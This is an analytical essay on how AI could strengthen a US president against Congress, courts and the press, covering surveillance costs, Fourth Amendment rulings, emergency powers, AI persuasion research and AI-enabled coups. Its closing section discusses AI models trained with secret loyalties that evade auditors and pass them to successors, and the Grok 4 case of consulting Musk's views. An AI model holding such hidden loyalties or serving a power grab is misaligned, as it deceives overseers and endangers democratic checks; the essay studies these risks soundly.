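Even a president who controlled every federal office would have to find out what people were doing before acting against them. For most of American history, this took so much labor that the government could watch only a few people at a time. Following one suspect day and night takes a team of officers, and somebody has to listen to each recorded call. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker that agents had put on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that long surveillance used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken".

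Smartphones and the internet made information easy to collect, but people still had to make sense of it. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI action plan as a White House adviser, told the podcast EconTalk (2026) that analysts' time was the "binding constraint" on the government's use of commercial data. Agencies could buy location records and web histories and combine them into a detailed picture of one person, but this was so slow that they saved it for important targets. With AI, Ball said, it is as if the intelligence agencies had tens of millions of analysts instead of thousands. Rozenshtein gives the military example of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analyzing video, which lets twenty people do work that once took 2,000.

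AI can also link records that reveal little separately. Guariglia (2026), an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described to a congressional subcommittee how a language model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque just from their visits to its website, reactions to its social media posts, and phone location during services. Nobody would have to suspect the person of anything first. The same method would identify members of a gun club or a union.

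### What would it cost to read a city's messages?

AI companies charge for each token, or fragment of a word, that a model reads or writes. Suppose each of a city's million residents sends 50 messages a day, averaging 15 words each. At 30 tokens per message, enough for the text, sender, recipient and time, each resident produces 547,500 tokens a year. If a model summarizes each resident's messages every month in 1,000 tokens, then condenses the twelve summaries into one of the same length, it would read 559,500 tokens and write 13,000 per resident a year.

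Google charges $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a model meant for simple work in bulk. At those prices, covering the whole city would cost about $200,000. The table shows the higher costs of more capable models. It uses Google's December 2026 price for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which will double in January, and the standard price for the newer Gemini 4 Argon.

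| Model | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Cost for the city | Cost per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | about $200,000 | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | about $470,000 | $0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | about $2.5 million | $2.50 |

A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 18 hours to read one resident's messages. Reading the whole city's messages would take more than 9,000 people working full-time for a year and cost over $900 million at $50 an hour.

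Camera footage is more expensive to analyze than text. If the city had 10,000 cameras and Flash-Lite processed one image per second from each, at an assumed 260 tokens per image, the analysis would cost about $25 million a year. Processing one image every ten seconds would cost about $2.5 million.

These figures leave out storage, engineers and staff to check the results. They also apply only if the government already has the messages, and today it could not lawfully seize a whole city's. But if reading them costs 20 cents a person, the expense will no longer protect people's privacy, which will depend on what the law lets the government collect.

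### What the Constitution protects

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause to believe the evidence is in the place they want to search. This rule applies only to a "search", and since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have decided what counts as one mainly by asking whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

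In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people generally lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to someone else, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. Under *United States v. Miller* (1976), police could get a customer's checks from a bank without a warrant, and under *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) they could get a customer's dialed numbers from a telephone company. The doctrine matters far more now because phone companies, app makers and cloud services hold records of much of what people do.

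The Court began to limit the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained records from Timothy Carpenter's phone company of the cell towers his phone had used. The justices held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because they reveal so much about a person's life and anyone who carries a phone creates them automatically. The justices kept the older rulings on bank records and dialed numbers, and left open whether police could obtain less than a week of location data without a warrant.

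On June 29, 2026, the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining even two hours of phone location records from Google was a search. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to find the phones that had been near the building. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then fuller data on nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

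Justice Elena Kagan wrote in the main opinion that such access gives the government a "virtual panopticon", after a prison design in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time. She reasoned that asking for only two hours of data does little to limit the government if it can pick any two hours from a record of everyone's movements. Two conservative justices, John Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, joined her opinion, as did the Court's other two liberals. ACLJ's *Supreme Court Victory* (2026), from a conservative legal group, and EFF's *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data* (2026), from a civil liberties group, both welcomed the ruling.

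The law professor Orin Kerr had argued for the opposite result in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), pointing out that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location history, whereas Carpenter could not have avoided creating his records. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly pressed people to turn the feature on without telling them how closely it would track them, and that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves a similar choice. Gorsuch agreed that the police had conducted a search, but he would drop the third-party doctrine and ask whether the records belonged to Chatrie. He doubted that most Americans expect no privacy in the information their banks and doctors hold.

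The ruling's reach is still uncertain. The justices left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid, and Google has since moved these records onto users' own devices, where it says it cannot search them for the police. Five weeks after the ruling, Carlton Reeves, a federal judge in Mississippi, refused to allow warrants for "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a cell tower, according to Court Watch's *Judge rules tower dumps search inherently unconstitutional*. But Fallon, a lawyer writing about *Chatrie*, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court had recently found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. A person's searches may be even more useful to the government than a map of their movements.

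### Buying what a warrant would cover

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the police demanded records from a company. Agencies can also buy similar records from data brokers, and Resch writes in *Surveillance for Sale* that no court appears to have directly decided whether they need a warrant to do so. He quotes Jake Laperruque, a privacy advocate, who compares the practice to paying a landlord $100 for a spare key instead of asking a judge for permission to search a home.

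Much of the location data comes from ordinary apps for weather, fitness, dating or games. Brokers pay developers to include code that reports the phone's location, sometimes even when nobody is using the app. They also collect locations from the automated auctions that decide which advertisement a phone will show. Each auction sends details of the phone to many potential advertisers, and the losing bidders can keep the information. Other brokers combine the data and resell it. Resch lists customs and immigration agencies and the Secret Service among the federal customers of such brokers.

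Agencies have a real legal argument for buying personal data. *Laundering Data* (Rahbar, 2022) explains that the Fourth Amendment does not regulate open-market transactions, so the government may be as free to buy as any private customer. Anti-abortion groups have used similar data to target people visiting Planned Parenthood clinics, according to Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data*. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government because it can arrest people, which is a reason to forbid a detective to use data that an activist can buy, even if the distinction seems odd.

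*End-Running Warrants*, an article in a Yale law journal, adds that these purchases break no existing statute. Most agencies accept the argument for buying, but Tokson (2024) found in *Government Purchases of Private Data* that some government bodies have concluded that the Fourth Amendment does apply. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has argued that its data raises no constitutional problem because it comes with advertising codes instead of phone numbers. This argument is weak because the addresses where a phone is located every night and every weekday are usually enough to identify its owner.

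*Chatrie* makes the agencies' position harder to defend. If ordinary phone use does not amount to sharing one's movements with the government, it is hard to see why an agency's payment to a data broker should change that. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, make this argument but do not expect courts to settle it soon. People rarely learn that an agency has bought their data, so few can sue, and *Chatrie* itself has been in the courts for years.

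Buying data also removes a company that might object. In Chatrie's case, the police first asked for more data and account details on all 19 users. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in a separate opinion that they narrowed the request only because Google insisted. A broker that makes its money by selling data has little reason to insist on a narrower request.

Other limits on government purchases of location data have been weak. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department's purchases had broken privacy rules, and the purchases stopped. Members of Congress say they later resumed, Location Business News reports in *Lawmakers Demand Probe of DHS Warrantless Location Data Purchases*. Montana has restricted such purchases by its own police, according to the ACLU, but a federal bill to require warrants passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate.

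A separate law, Section 702, lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, and they also collect some Americans' messages this way. The law lapsed in June 2026, but Resch explains that collection can continue until about March 2027 under approvals a court had already given. Guariglia (2026) reports in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* that some lawmakers were trying to renew the law by November.

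Ball points out that national security law often does not count the analysis of bought data as surveillance. A promise to obey the law on domestic surveillance may therefore still allow an agency to buy records on millions of Americans and use AI to analyze them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was partly about this gap. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post about the dispute, proposes that AI developers track the use of their models to analyze or identify people in bulk, as they already track the risk that models will help build biological weapons.

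### If officials punished every breach

Once the government can see most breaches of the law, it can also punish many more of them. The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and far more regulations, so officials have always had to ignore most minor breaches. Courts accept this discretion. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review such refusals, partly because an agency must decide how to spend a limited budget.

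Rozenshtein imagines a president who no longer faces scarce enforcement resources and orders Homeland Security to build a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts a case against each of them. The president could argue that the duty to see that the laws are "faithfully executed" permits this. A bolder president might say that the duty requires it, because a shortage of staff was the only excuse for doing less.

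If software caught every violation, punishment would exceed what Congress intended, because legislators set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would mostly pursue serious cases. Suppose a million people a year break a rule that carries a $500 fine, and officials catch 1 percent of them, so fines total $5 million. If software caught everyone, most people would soon obey the rule. But even if violations fell by 90 percent, fines would total $50 million, although Congress had changed nothing. Anyone who broke the rule by accident would be a hundred times more likely to be fined.

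Stricter enforcement would be an improvement for some laws. Weak enforcement of tax, pollution and wage laws hurts people who follow the rules, and Congress presumably wanted fewer breaches when it passed those laws. Strict enforcement could also push legislators to repeal rules that nobody wants enforced. But a president who liked the new power could veto the repeal, which is the ratchet Gorsuch described in *Slaughter*.

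Complete enforcement would also be limited by shortages that software cannot remove. Criminal trials need judges and juries, and deportations need officers and detention space. Complete enforcement is therefore most likely where an agency can impose the penalty itself, by issuing a fine, canceling a visa or refusing a benefit. Even there, a president who fined millions of voters would soon become unpopular.

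### Choosing whom to pursue

A president has more to gain from detecting every breach of the law and punishing only some than from punishing them all. In 1940 Robert Jackson, Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, warned federal prosecutors that the law books contained so many crimes that a prosecutor could pick a person first and then look for an offense.

AI could make it much easier to find violations by a government's critics, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each person is subject to 100 minor rules and has a 3 percent chance of breaking each one in a given year. If these chances are independent, fewer than 5 percent of people will break none (0.97^100), so about 950 of 1,000 critics will have broken at least one. If an investigator needs 200 hours to examine one person, checking all 1,000 would occupy 100 investigators for a year. At the prices in the table, a model could read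 a year of the critics' messages for between $200 and $2,500.

In 1972, President Richard Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of people linked to the campaign of Nixon's Democratic opponent and asked for investigations. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. If software had chosen whom to audit, the White House might not have needed Walters's cooperation. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* calls this kind of danger a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter".

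The Internal Revenue Service also singled out political groups under Barack Obama, although nobody showed that the White House had ordered it. Officials used a short list of search terms, such as "Tea Party", to pick out conservative groups that had applied for tax exemption and scrutinize them more closely. A later review found that they had flagged some left-wing names too. A language model could sort people by their opinions without such a list, which would make the bias harder to find afterwards.

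Defendants can argue that prosecutors singled them out, but they seldom win. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the government prosecuted a man who had written to officials saying he would not register for the draft, but left alone many others who had quietly failed to register. The Supreme Court upheld the prosecution because he had not shown that officials chose him for his protest. It accepted that searching for the others would have been difficult and costly.

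If software had already found everyone who broke a law, the government could not claim that it charged only the offenders it knew about. If officials had a list of a million violations and pursued only the president's critics, the list would be strong evidence of selective prosecution. But the defendant would have to see the list, and under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), courts do not order prosecutors to hand over such records until the defendant produces some evidence that they did not charge others in a similar position.

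### Where better enforcement helps

Human discretion is often unfair as well. Officers stop some people and wave others through, and software that treated identical breaches the same way could reduce this bias. Rozenshtein concedes that the Constitution, which promises equal protection and fair procedure, might even favor such a system. His concession is most convincing when the facts are simple and the government holds the same information about everyone, as with a late tax return, and less convincing when the government watches some people more closely than others. If a city has cameras in only half its neighborhoods, software that treats every recorded breach alike will still punish only breaches in those neighborhoods. A president could also automate immigration enforcement and neglect tax fraud, or the reverse, even if the software were consistent within each area of law.

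Accurate tools can spare innocent people too. In Chatrie's case, location data let the police drop 16 of the 19 phone users without learning their names. Those people still lost some privacy, because the police got fuller data on nine users, and for three of them it showed trips to places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

How well accuracy protects people also depends on how many of them the police search. Rozenshtein reports that the best facial recognition is more than 99.9 percent accurate. An error rate of 0.1 percent is very low when police compare a photograph with one suspect, but it would produce about 1,000 false matches if they compared it with a million residents. Officials are supposed to catch these mistakes, but Guariglia warned the subcommittee that people short of time tend to approve whatever the system recommends. Accuracy is therefore a good argument for using AI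 to check a suspect police already have reason to investigate, but a much weaker one for scanning everybody.

AI could also monitor the police. Body cameras record far more than supervisors can review. A department with 1,000 officers, each recording four hours on 200 shifts a year, would produce 800,000 hours of recordings. If Google billed Flash-Lite's audio at 25 tokens per second, as it does for another of its models, Flash-Lite could process all of the sound for about $22,000 and flag threats, slurs and unexplained stops for a person to check. This would work well if someone outside the chain of command, such as a court or a city council that oversees its own police, could get the recordings. It would do less to restrain a president, who controls the federal agencies that hold their officers' recordings and could use the same software to find officers who had objected to an order.

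## Could AI outpace Congress, the courts and the press?

Legislators, judges and reporters can check a president who misuses surveillance or enforcement. They mostly respond after the fact, though, and they have to learn of the misuse while they can still change the outcome. Rozenshtein fears that permanent emergencies, secret military AI and a flood of government messages could keep them from responding in time.

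### Emergencies without an end

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to rein presidents in. A Senate committee had found four outdated emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt declared during the bank crisis of 1933, as Little recounts on the History Channel's website. The Act ended them. A president must now announce an emergency publicly, and it lapses after a year unless the president renews it. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, the Act does not specify what a president may do during an emergency. Other statutes grant those powers, and Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counts nearly 100 provisions that require only a declaration.

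Presidents rely most on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The law lets them freeze property, block payments and restrict trade when a threat comes wholly or largely from abroad. Barack Obama used it against foreign hackers in April 2015, and Trump and Biden have kept that emergency in effect since, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump later revoked, also built on that emergency.

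At least 47 emergencies were in force in late June 2026, according to the dates and renewal notices on the Brennan Center's list. The oldest, concerning Iran, dates from November 1979. Most impose sanctions on foreign governments or groups and hardly affect daily life in the United States. In August, Trump declared another in the order *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). The order lets the energy secretary prohibit deals with foreign entities that the government considers a security risk (Willrich, *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*, 2026).

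The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, with twelve Republican senators joining the Democrats. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but only because Biden signed the resolution.

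Between 1981 and January 2025, presidents declared about seven national emergencies per four-year term, and Trump declared that many in his first month back, The Spokesman-Review reported. Diamond, whose organization works on environmental law, objects especially to the energy emergency. Federal agencies cited an energy shortage to justify keeping coal plants open and cutting back environmental reviews, while the administration was trying to stop wind farms. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation is a free-market group that often opposes environmental regulation. Its paper *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) blames recent administrations of both parties and predicts that the next president will inherit and expand these powers.

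Rozenshtein describes how AI could add to this. In one scenario, a foreign government uses AI to attack the power grid, the banks or the water supply. Within hours, the president invokes emergency statutes and the constitutional powers of the commander in chief, and AI systems start monitoring network traffic and screening payments. The attack ends within two days, but the monitoring remains in place for the next emergency. Eventually the president's own AI systems might assess threats and so help decide what counts as an emergency.

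He argues that emergencies used to be rare and short, which limited the powers that came with them. The Brennan Center's list doesn't fit that history well, since the country has been under at least one declared emergency continuously for 47 years. AI could change who feels the effects. Sanctions mostly fall on foreigners, but an attack on American banks would give a president reasons to watch Americans' payments. Frequent attacks would also make each renewal easier to defend, because the threat would be real.

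A president could also use emergency powers against AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor in December 2026 and demanded a pause on advanced systems, according to Raw Story's *Alarms blare as 'unprecedented threat' facing US roils lawmaker* (2026). His speech had no legal effect, but a president who agreed with him could try to impose the pause by declaring an emergency.

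### What the tariff ruling limits

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not allow a president to impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, then taxed imports from almost every country. The government relied on IEEPA's permission to "regulate" imports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the majority noted that the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. IEEPA also lists "regulate" with eight other verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", none of which raises revenue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, replied that Americans have understood tariffs as a way to regulate foreign commerce since the country's founding.

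Chief Justice Roberts also wanted to apply a broader rule, the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress for measures of great economic or political importance. Only Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him on this point. The three liberal justices thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough.

The majority decided what the statute permits, and its reasoning did not depend on whether the emergencies were genuine. Courts usually proceed this way. Diamond explains that judges often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question, but will stop a president who exceeds the powers a statute gives. Biden lost in the same way when he used the COVID-19 emergency to cancel more than $400 billion in student loans. Some judges have gone further and examined the facts. A judge Trump had appointed blocked his use of the National Guard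 in Oregon because his reasons were "simply untethered to facts".

A president responding to a cyberattack would have a stronger case than Trump had on tariffs, because freezing foreign hackers' assets is what IEEPA was written for. Monitoring all domestic network traffic would be harder to justify, since the statute's powers concern foreign interests in property and trade. Opponents could make that argument in court only if they knew about the monitoring.

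### The double black box

Congress, the courts and the press might not know if AI had outpaced them. The law professor Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for opaque AI systems that the government uses in secret. The AI is the inner box because engineers can record every calculation a large model makes and still be unable to explain why it marked one ship as hostile and ignored another. An official who acts on the result may not be able to explain it either, so a congressional committee could question that official under oath and learn very little.

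Courts have accepted opaque software even when no military secrets are involved. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* describes how Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected a defendant's challenge, although the judges acknowledged that the program was opaque.

Secrecy also limits oversight, because the executive branch decides what to classify and largely controls who may see it. In lawsuits, it can also invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence. The Supreme Court recognized this privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The justices let the Air Force withhold the report, and they did not read it before deciding. The government declassified the report decades later. It described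 poor maintenance and contained no details of the secret equipment on board.

Guariglia told Congress that commercial secrecy adds to the problem. When agencies buy AI from private companies, the training data and methods may be trade secrets as well as classified, so plaintiffs and independent auditors cannot examine them. The public may then never learn that a system made a mistake.

Secret AI systems are hard to oversee because outsiders must overcome both government secrecy and the opacity of the models themselves. Outside engineers may know how to test a model but have no security clearance, while members of the intelligence committees have clearance but few technical staff. The opacity is probably easier to deal with than the secrecy. Experts with access could run a targeting system on thousands of past cases and count its errors, even if nobody could explain any single decision. They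 would need the executive branch to grant that access or Congress to insist on it.

### Too fast for an injunction

Rozenshtein adds speed to the two obstacles to oversight that Deeks describes, national security secrecy and the opacity of AI. In his example, a foreign military's AI probes the East Coast's electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. In about a second, an American system detects the probe, rejects milder responses and launches a counterattack under instructions that officials approved in advance. Three minutes later, it has disabled the other country's air defenses and disrupted its power supply. An officer learns of the counterattack at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders from CNN later that day.

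Courts usually restrain the executive with an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Someone with a stake in the matter must first learn what the government is doing, file a lawsuit, and persuade a judge that money could not repair the harm. In an urgent case, a judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but the counterattack in Rozenshtein's example would be long over by then. The judge could only forbid another, and even that order would be hard to get. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused to let a man whom police had choked seek an injunction against chokeholds, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again.

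Judicial review can be slow even when the challengers win. Trump announced the first emergency tariffs on February 1, 2025, more than a year before the Supreme Court ruled against them. Lower courts had found the tariffs unlawful but suspended their own decisions during the appeals, so importers kept paying. Such a delay matters more for a military strike, which cannot be undone, than for tariffs, which the government can refund.

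Congress would also have difficulty checking an operation that lasts three minutes. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress agrees to continue. The operation would be over long before either deadline.

This speed does not clearly benefit the president. In Rozenshtein's own example, the president has no part in the decision, and the power belongs to whoever wrote the system's instructions. Those instructions exist before any attack, so Congress could demand to see them and forbid some responses in advance. Speed therefore prevents oversight mainly when the instructions are secret. Most of what presidents do at home, such as deporting people or canceling grants, also takes days or weeks, which gives judges time to intervene.

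### Drowning out the critics

The First Amendment stops the government from suppressing other people's speech, but it hardly restricts what the government itself says. Under the government speech doctrine, a city can choose the monuments in its park and a state can choose the messages on its license plates. Rozenshtein points out that the doctrine doesn't limit how much the government can say. Until now, the practical limit has been labor, because more messages needed more writers.

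Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which a White House system fills social media with messages tailored to each reader. A parent in Ohio who worries about crime reads that the congressional investigation threatens police funding, alongside invented local crime statistics. A law student next door reads that the investigation is a partisan witch hunt. Leaked documents suggest that a Chinese company, GoLaxy, has already built a similar system. Rozenshtein says China has used it against protesters in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan.

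American law puts some limits on such a campaign. Officials may not coerce private companies into silencing critics, although this is hard to enforce. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two Republican-led states and several social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts, and the Supreme Court ruled that they had no standing to sue. Congress also forbids agencies to spend money on covert propaganda. The Government Accountability Office, which cannot punish violations, found that George W. Bush's administration broke this rule with videos made to look like news reports, and that the Environmental Protection Agency under Obama broke it with a social media campaign.

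The largest test yet of how well AI changes political opinions is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the conversations moved them by about 9 points on average. The most persuasive combination of methods moved them by about 16 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26. Among participants surveyed again a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained.

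Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which is central to Rozenshtein's example, added very little. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

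Effects were smaller in a presidential race. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. The shift toward Harris was still roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for television advertisements. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

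These results are weak evidence about what happens when a government floods public debate. The participants had agreed to take part, gave the AI several minutes of attention and heard nobody argue the other side. Most people scroll past political messages they did not ask for. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025), by the political scientist Joshua Kalla and others, tried to account for the difficulty of reaching voters. It estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but found that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand.

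A flood of false reports could also work without persuading anyone. If people cannot find the real report of a congressional hearing among thousands of invented ones, they may give up looking, but none of these experiments tested that. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues write that plausible falsehoods are now far easier to produce than to check. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, calls imitating Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters and urged them not to vote.

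The experiments are more relevant to the danger that a government could influence the instructions chatbots receive. The researchers tested long conversations with chatbots, which many people already choose to have, so a government with that influence could reach those people without flooding the public with messages.

### Can the other branches keep up?

Legislators, judges and reporters can use AI too. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) says that by the end of 2024, 20 percent of staff in state legislatures reported using it and another 40 percent were considering it. The French government built a model to help its parliament deal with amendments. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has asked AI models for a second opinion on the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts. Schneier and Sanders think AI increases the power of whoever uses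 it, so its effect on democracy depends on how widely people share it.

Journalists may gain a great deal from AI. If a court ordered an agency to release a million pages of records, at about 700 tokens a page, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could read them all for $210. A local newspaper could afford that, though its reporters would still have to call people to confirm what the model found.

Software cannot easily speed up Congress's bargaining, because its 535 members have to agree with each other, while the executive has one head. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill takes 300 days, with 60 for research and drafting and 240 for bargaining and votes. An executive order takes 32 days, with 30 for research and drafting and two for the president's decision. If AI cuts research and drafting time by 90 percent in both branches, the bill takes 246 days and the order takes five. Both branches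 get faster, but the president goes from being about nine times as fast as Congress to almost 50 times as fast.

Congress could close some of this gap in speed by letting party leaders use AI to write bills that members simply accept. Schneier and Sanders warn that legislators doing this would hand their power to their leaders. If Congress acted as one person, it would be quicker but less useful as a check on the president.

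AI could also add to the other branches' work. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a million well-written submissions could overwhelm an agency even if none of them broke a rule. Congressional offices could be overwhelmed by letters in the same way, and courts by lawsuits.

Supporters of a faster executive reply that China will not wait for Congress, which is the main objection to federal safeguards on AI, according to the Stimson Center. This is a good argument for automatic defenses against cyberattacks, because a human committee cannot respond in milliseconds, but a poor one for letting a president set tariffs or monitor Americans' payments alone. Congress can also move quickly when its members agree. It authorized military force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and presidents were still relying on that authorization more than two decades later.

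Congress, the courts and the press gain most from AI where one person can act without waiting for a majority. One judge can block an order, one senator's staff can search thousands of contracts, and one reporter can expose a secret program. All of them need the records first, because AI cannot help them read a classified file that the executive branch refuses to hand over.

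## Could it end in a seizure of power?

A court order or an act of Congress restrains a president only if other people act on it. Judges command no troops, and Congress relies on the executive branch to carry out its laws. Some researchers fear that AI will eventually let a leader ignore the courts and Congress, because machines could do the work of officials and soldiers who might have refused to go along. They call this an AI-enabled coup, a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of the human supporters it would once have needed. No such coup has occurred, so the case for worrying about one rests on the history of ordinary coups and on predictions about what AI will be able to do.

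### Backsliding and coups

A coup is a sudden and illegal seizure of power. In democratic backsliding, an elected leader weakens the courts, the legislature and the press over several years, often by legal means, while elections continue. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford group Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that backsliding can end in an "executive coup", in which a head of state removes the last real check on the office. People may disagree about whether or when this has happened. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020.

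Mature democracies have resisted sudden coups much better than backsliding. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar report more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010. Almost none happen in mature democracies, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. Backsliding all the way to dictatorship is also rare, but Davidson considers Hungary a democracy that recently moved far in that direction. He notes that many commentators see the same process in the United States.

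By these definitions, Trump's disputed firings and unspent appropriations are at most backsliding, because courts still rule against him and voters still choose Congress. Supporters of the unitary executive theory would not consider many of the firings backsliding at all.

### Why coups have needed helpers

In December 2024 South Korea's elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Several commanders refused orders, legislators voted against the decree, and Yoon lifted it within hours. The refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to Forethought's 2026 article *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

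One soldier's refusal also affects what other soldiers do. Davidson relies here on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another and so side with whoever they expect to win. Soldiers who hate a government may obey it for years because they expect everyone else to. If that expectation changes, they may accept new rulers whom they like even less. A small part of an army can therefore take over a country if the rest stands aside.

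An American officer who considered joining a coup would expect nearly everyone else to oppose it, and would probably expect to end up in prison. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would have to change the minds of thousands of people who believe this before any of them raised the alarm.

Rulers also need cooperation after they take power, because somebody has to collect taxes, run the power stations and keep the records. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

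### Doing without the helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could remove the need for all this cooperation. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can also control robots. In April 2025 they wrote that such systems were far beyond the AI of the time, though many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years.

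A leader with such systems could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to one person. The leader need not be planning a coup when this begins. Most heads of organizations want staff who carry out instructions, and a president, as commander in chief, has a respectable reason to want military systems to obey. The Forethought researchers imagine a country that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival. Its engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which the robots should follow if the two conflict.

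Someone could also give an AI model a secret loyalty to one person or group. The researchers think the head of an AI company is the most likely to do this, because company leaders have the most control over how a model is trained. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to later models, including ones the government buys.

There is some evidence that hidden loyalties are possible. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) reports that people can already train simple versions into openly available models, and that auditors who can only question the model fail to detect them. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, describes an experiment in which auditors found a hidden goal only when they could examine the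 training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. But a small model with a narrow hidden habit is very different from one that plots for years on someone's behalf. The Forethought researchers thought in 2025 that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult.

The nearest thing to a real case was probably an accident. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. The company called this unintended, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026).

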